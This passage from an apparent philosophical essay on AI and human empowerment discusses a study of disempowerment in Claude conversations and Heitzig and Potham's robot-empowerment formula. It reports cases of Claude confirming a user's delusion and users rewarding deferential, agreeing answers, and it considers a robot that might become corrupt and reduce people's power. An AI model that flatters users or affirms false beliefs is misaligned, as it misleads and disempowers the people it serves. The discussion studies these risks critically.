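Unlike Sesha, who did not choose to be dependent, many people hand over decisions they could make themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma led the study while at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. On a test set, over 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

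Their definition of disempowerment does not mention how many options a person has. A person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. The researchers usually could not see a user's real values, so they mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. Anthropic gives the rates of severe potential in its own summary:

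| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | A user relies on Claude to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | A user leaves decisions in many parts of life to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

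Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% a user seemed to have acted against their own values. The second figure amounts to roughly one apparent case of distorted action for every fifty conversations in which the potential for it was moderate or severe. In one group of cases, people sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers saw each conversation separately and few people return to a chatbot to say they regret following its advice.

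### High ratings for giving way

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. The rate fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against her values or adopted a value judgment that was not her own. It stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false.

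In Sharma and colleagues' study, users gave better ratings when Claude made more of the decisions or simply agreed with them. This is awkward for anyone who defends empowerment as a way of giving people what they prefer. In Ellis and colleagues' study, by contrast, most programmers preferred the assistant that left decisions to them. People who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical, and nobody asked them what they would have thought of a different answer. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term ratings may be a poor guide to people's interests, but they also allow that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

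Regret gives some support to the first explanation. If a woman sends her sister a message Claude wrote and regrets it an hour later, her regret is evidence that her thumbs up didn't reflect what she wanted. But it isn't evidence about people who hand over a decision and remain content. If their desire to defer is lasting and well informed, a designer who works against it needs a reason other than their preferences.

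### What counting options leaves out

The standard Sharma and colleagues propose in *Who's in Charge?* can detect a harm that channel capacity cannot. A woman who asks Claude to write to her sister can still write the message herself, so by a count of options she has lost nothing and has gained a draft. Effective empowerment falls when a person becomes predictable, so if she always does what Claude suggests, her score is close to zero, however carefully she chose to trust it. Under Sharma and colleagues' standard, whether she has been disempowered depends on whether the message expresses what she values.

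Under the definition, people with few options are also not necessarily disempowered. A prisoner, for example, can understand his situation and act on his own values within it. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS has lost a skill but is not disempowered. Sharma and colleagues state that deference is not in itself disempowerment, since children rightly defer to parents and some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority. They add that such relationships can still do harm, especially without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

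This account explains chosen dependence better than a count of options does, but it rests on a fuller view of how people should live. The researchers hold that each person must discover her values for herself, and they relate this to the work of the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. Someone who practises obedience because she believes God or her tradition has already settled what is right could reject this view. She might also object that they classify relying on somebody else's moral judgment as potential disempowerment. They reply in effect that potential disempowerment is not in itself harm. A doctor also has the potential to disempower a patient, and whether she does depends on whether she acts in what the patient considers his best interests.

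The definition is hard to apply to Sesha at all. She has likes and dislikes, but the researchers reserve the word "values" for deeper principles that guide a person across many situations. They also accept that a user's immediate safety should take precedence over empowerment in an acute crisis, when an assistant that focused on empowerment could delay the help the user needs.

### A robot that plans for its own failure

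Heitzig and Potham's formula does not penalize dependence on the robot. A man scores the same whether he cooks a meal himself or the robot cooks it for him. If the robot's model of the world treats the robot as always available, never learning to cook does not lower his score.

They therefore suggest an optional addition, which makes the robot plan as if at each step it might stop working, either for a while or for good. An example shows the effect. Suppose a man can have any of 16 dishes when the robot cooks, but can make only one by himself. If the robot spends this year teaching him, he will have a choice of four dishes this year. After that he will be able to make eight alone, and will still have all 16 while the robot works. With ξ, η and ρ at 1, and ignoring discounting, the robot tries to minimise the sum over the years of 1 divided by the number of dishes. For this year and the next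 ten, the sums are:

| Assumed chance that the robot fails for good after this year | Sum if it only cooks | Sum if it teaches him | What the robot favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.88 | Cooking |
| 5% | 1.16 | 0.91 | Teaching |

The robot switches to teaching when the assumed chance of failure exceeds about 2%. If its real chance of failure were one in a thousand, a robot using an accurate estimate would keep cooking. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting the assumed rate above 1 − γ_r rather than basing it on the robot's actual reliability. If γ_r is 0.95 a year, the robot would plan as though it had more than a 5% chance of failing each year. Set this way, the rate is another normative parameter, because it determines how much convenience people must give up now to be able to manage without the robot later.

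In a second version, the robot plans as if it might one day become corrupt and start reducing people's power. This gives it a reason to avoid gaining control it could later use against them. The first version misses this danger, which matters because a man who relies on a machine for everything is worse off if it turns against him than if it merely stops.

The adjustment could also help people who will never be independent. No amount of teaching would enable Sesha to live alone, but a robot that planned for its own failure could still make sure she had human carers. Kittay would have no reason to oppose this, since it would guard against dependence on one machine.

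### When reducing dependence respects people

The man in the kitchen may not want lessons. The robot can treat him as able to decide for himself by telling him once what would happen if it broke down and offering to teach him. Serving fewer dishes until he learns would override him for the sake of an independence he has declined. The robot could also reduce the risk without changing him, by stocking his freezer and giving him the number of a café that delivers. The adjustment does not guarantee that the robot will choose these gentler measures, since lessons may add more dishes.

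Sometimes Claude only needs to ask a question. Before drafting the message to the sister, it could ask the woman what she wants her sister to understand. Sharma and colleagues count asking for a user's consent, or directing her back to her own values, as ways to avoid disempowering her. The woman may answer that she is exhausted and just wants something polite. Claude can then write it. Asking her again for every message would show little regard for the answer she already gave.

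It is harder to know what to do when a person seems to depend on the assistant for everything. One group of users in the study consulted Claude about choices as small as "should I shower or eat first". Suppose two people send this message. One has a brain injury and uses the answers to get through the morning and out to work, much as Heumann would use an attendant. The other managed well until last year and has stopped trusting her own judgment. Helping the second person decide for herself may restore something she misses, but withholding an answer from the first takes away help she needs to get through the day. The message and the number of options are the same in both cases, so an assistant could distinguish them only by learning how each person lived before and what she would like to be able to do again.

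An assistant would also need to know who else could help. About a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed. Refusing to let such a person depend on the assistant could leave her with nobody. The assistant would do better to keep helping while looking for a friend, relative or doctor who could share the work.

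People also need to know whether what they depend on deserves their trust. Kittay adds to Pryor's story that trust is good for a person only if those he relies on are trustworthy. Pryor could get to know the people who helped him across the room, but someone who tells a chatbot "you know better than me" is also relying on a company whose staff she has never met and which may earn more the longer she keeps asking.
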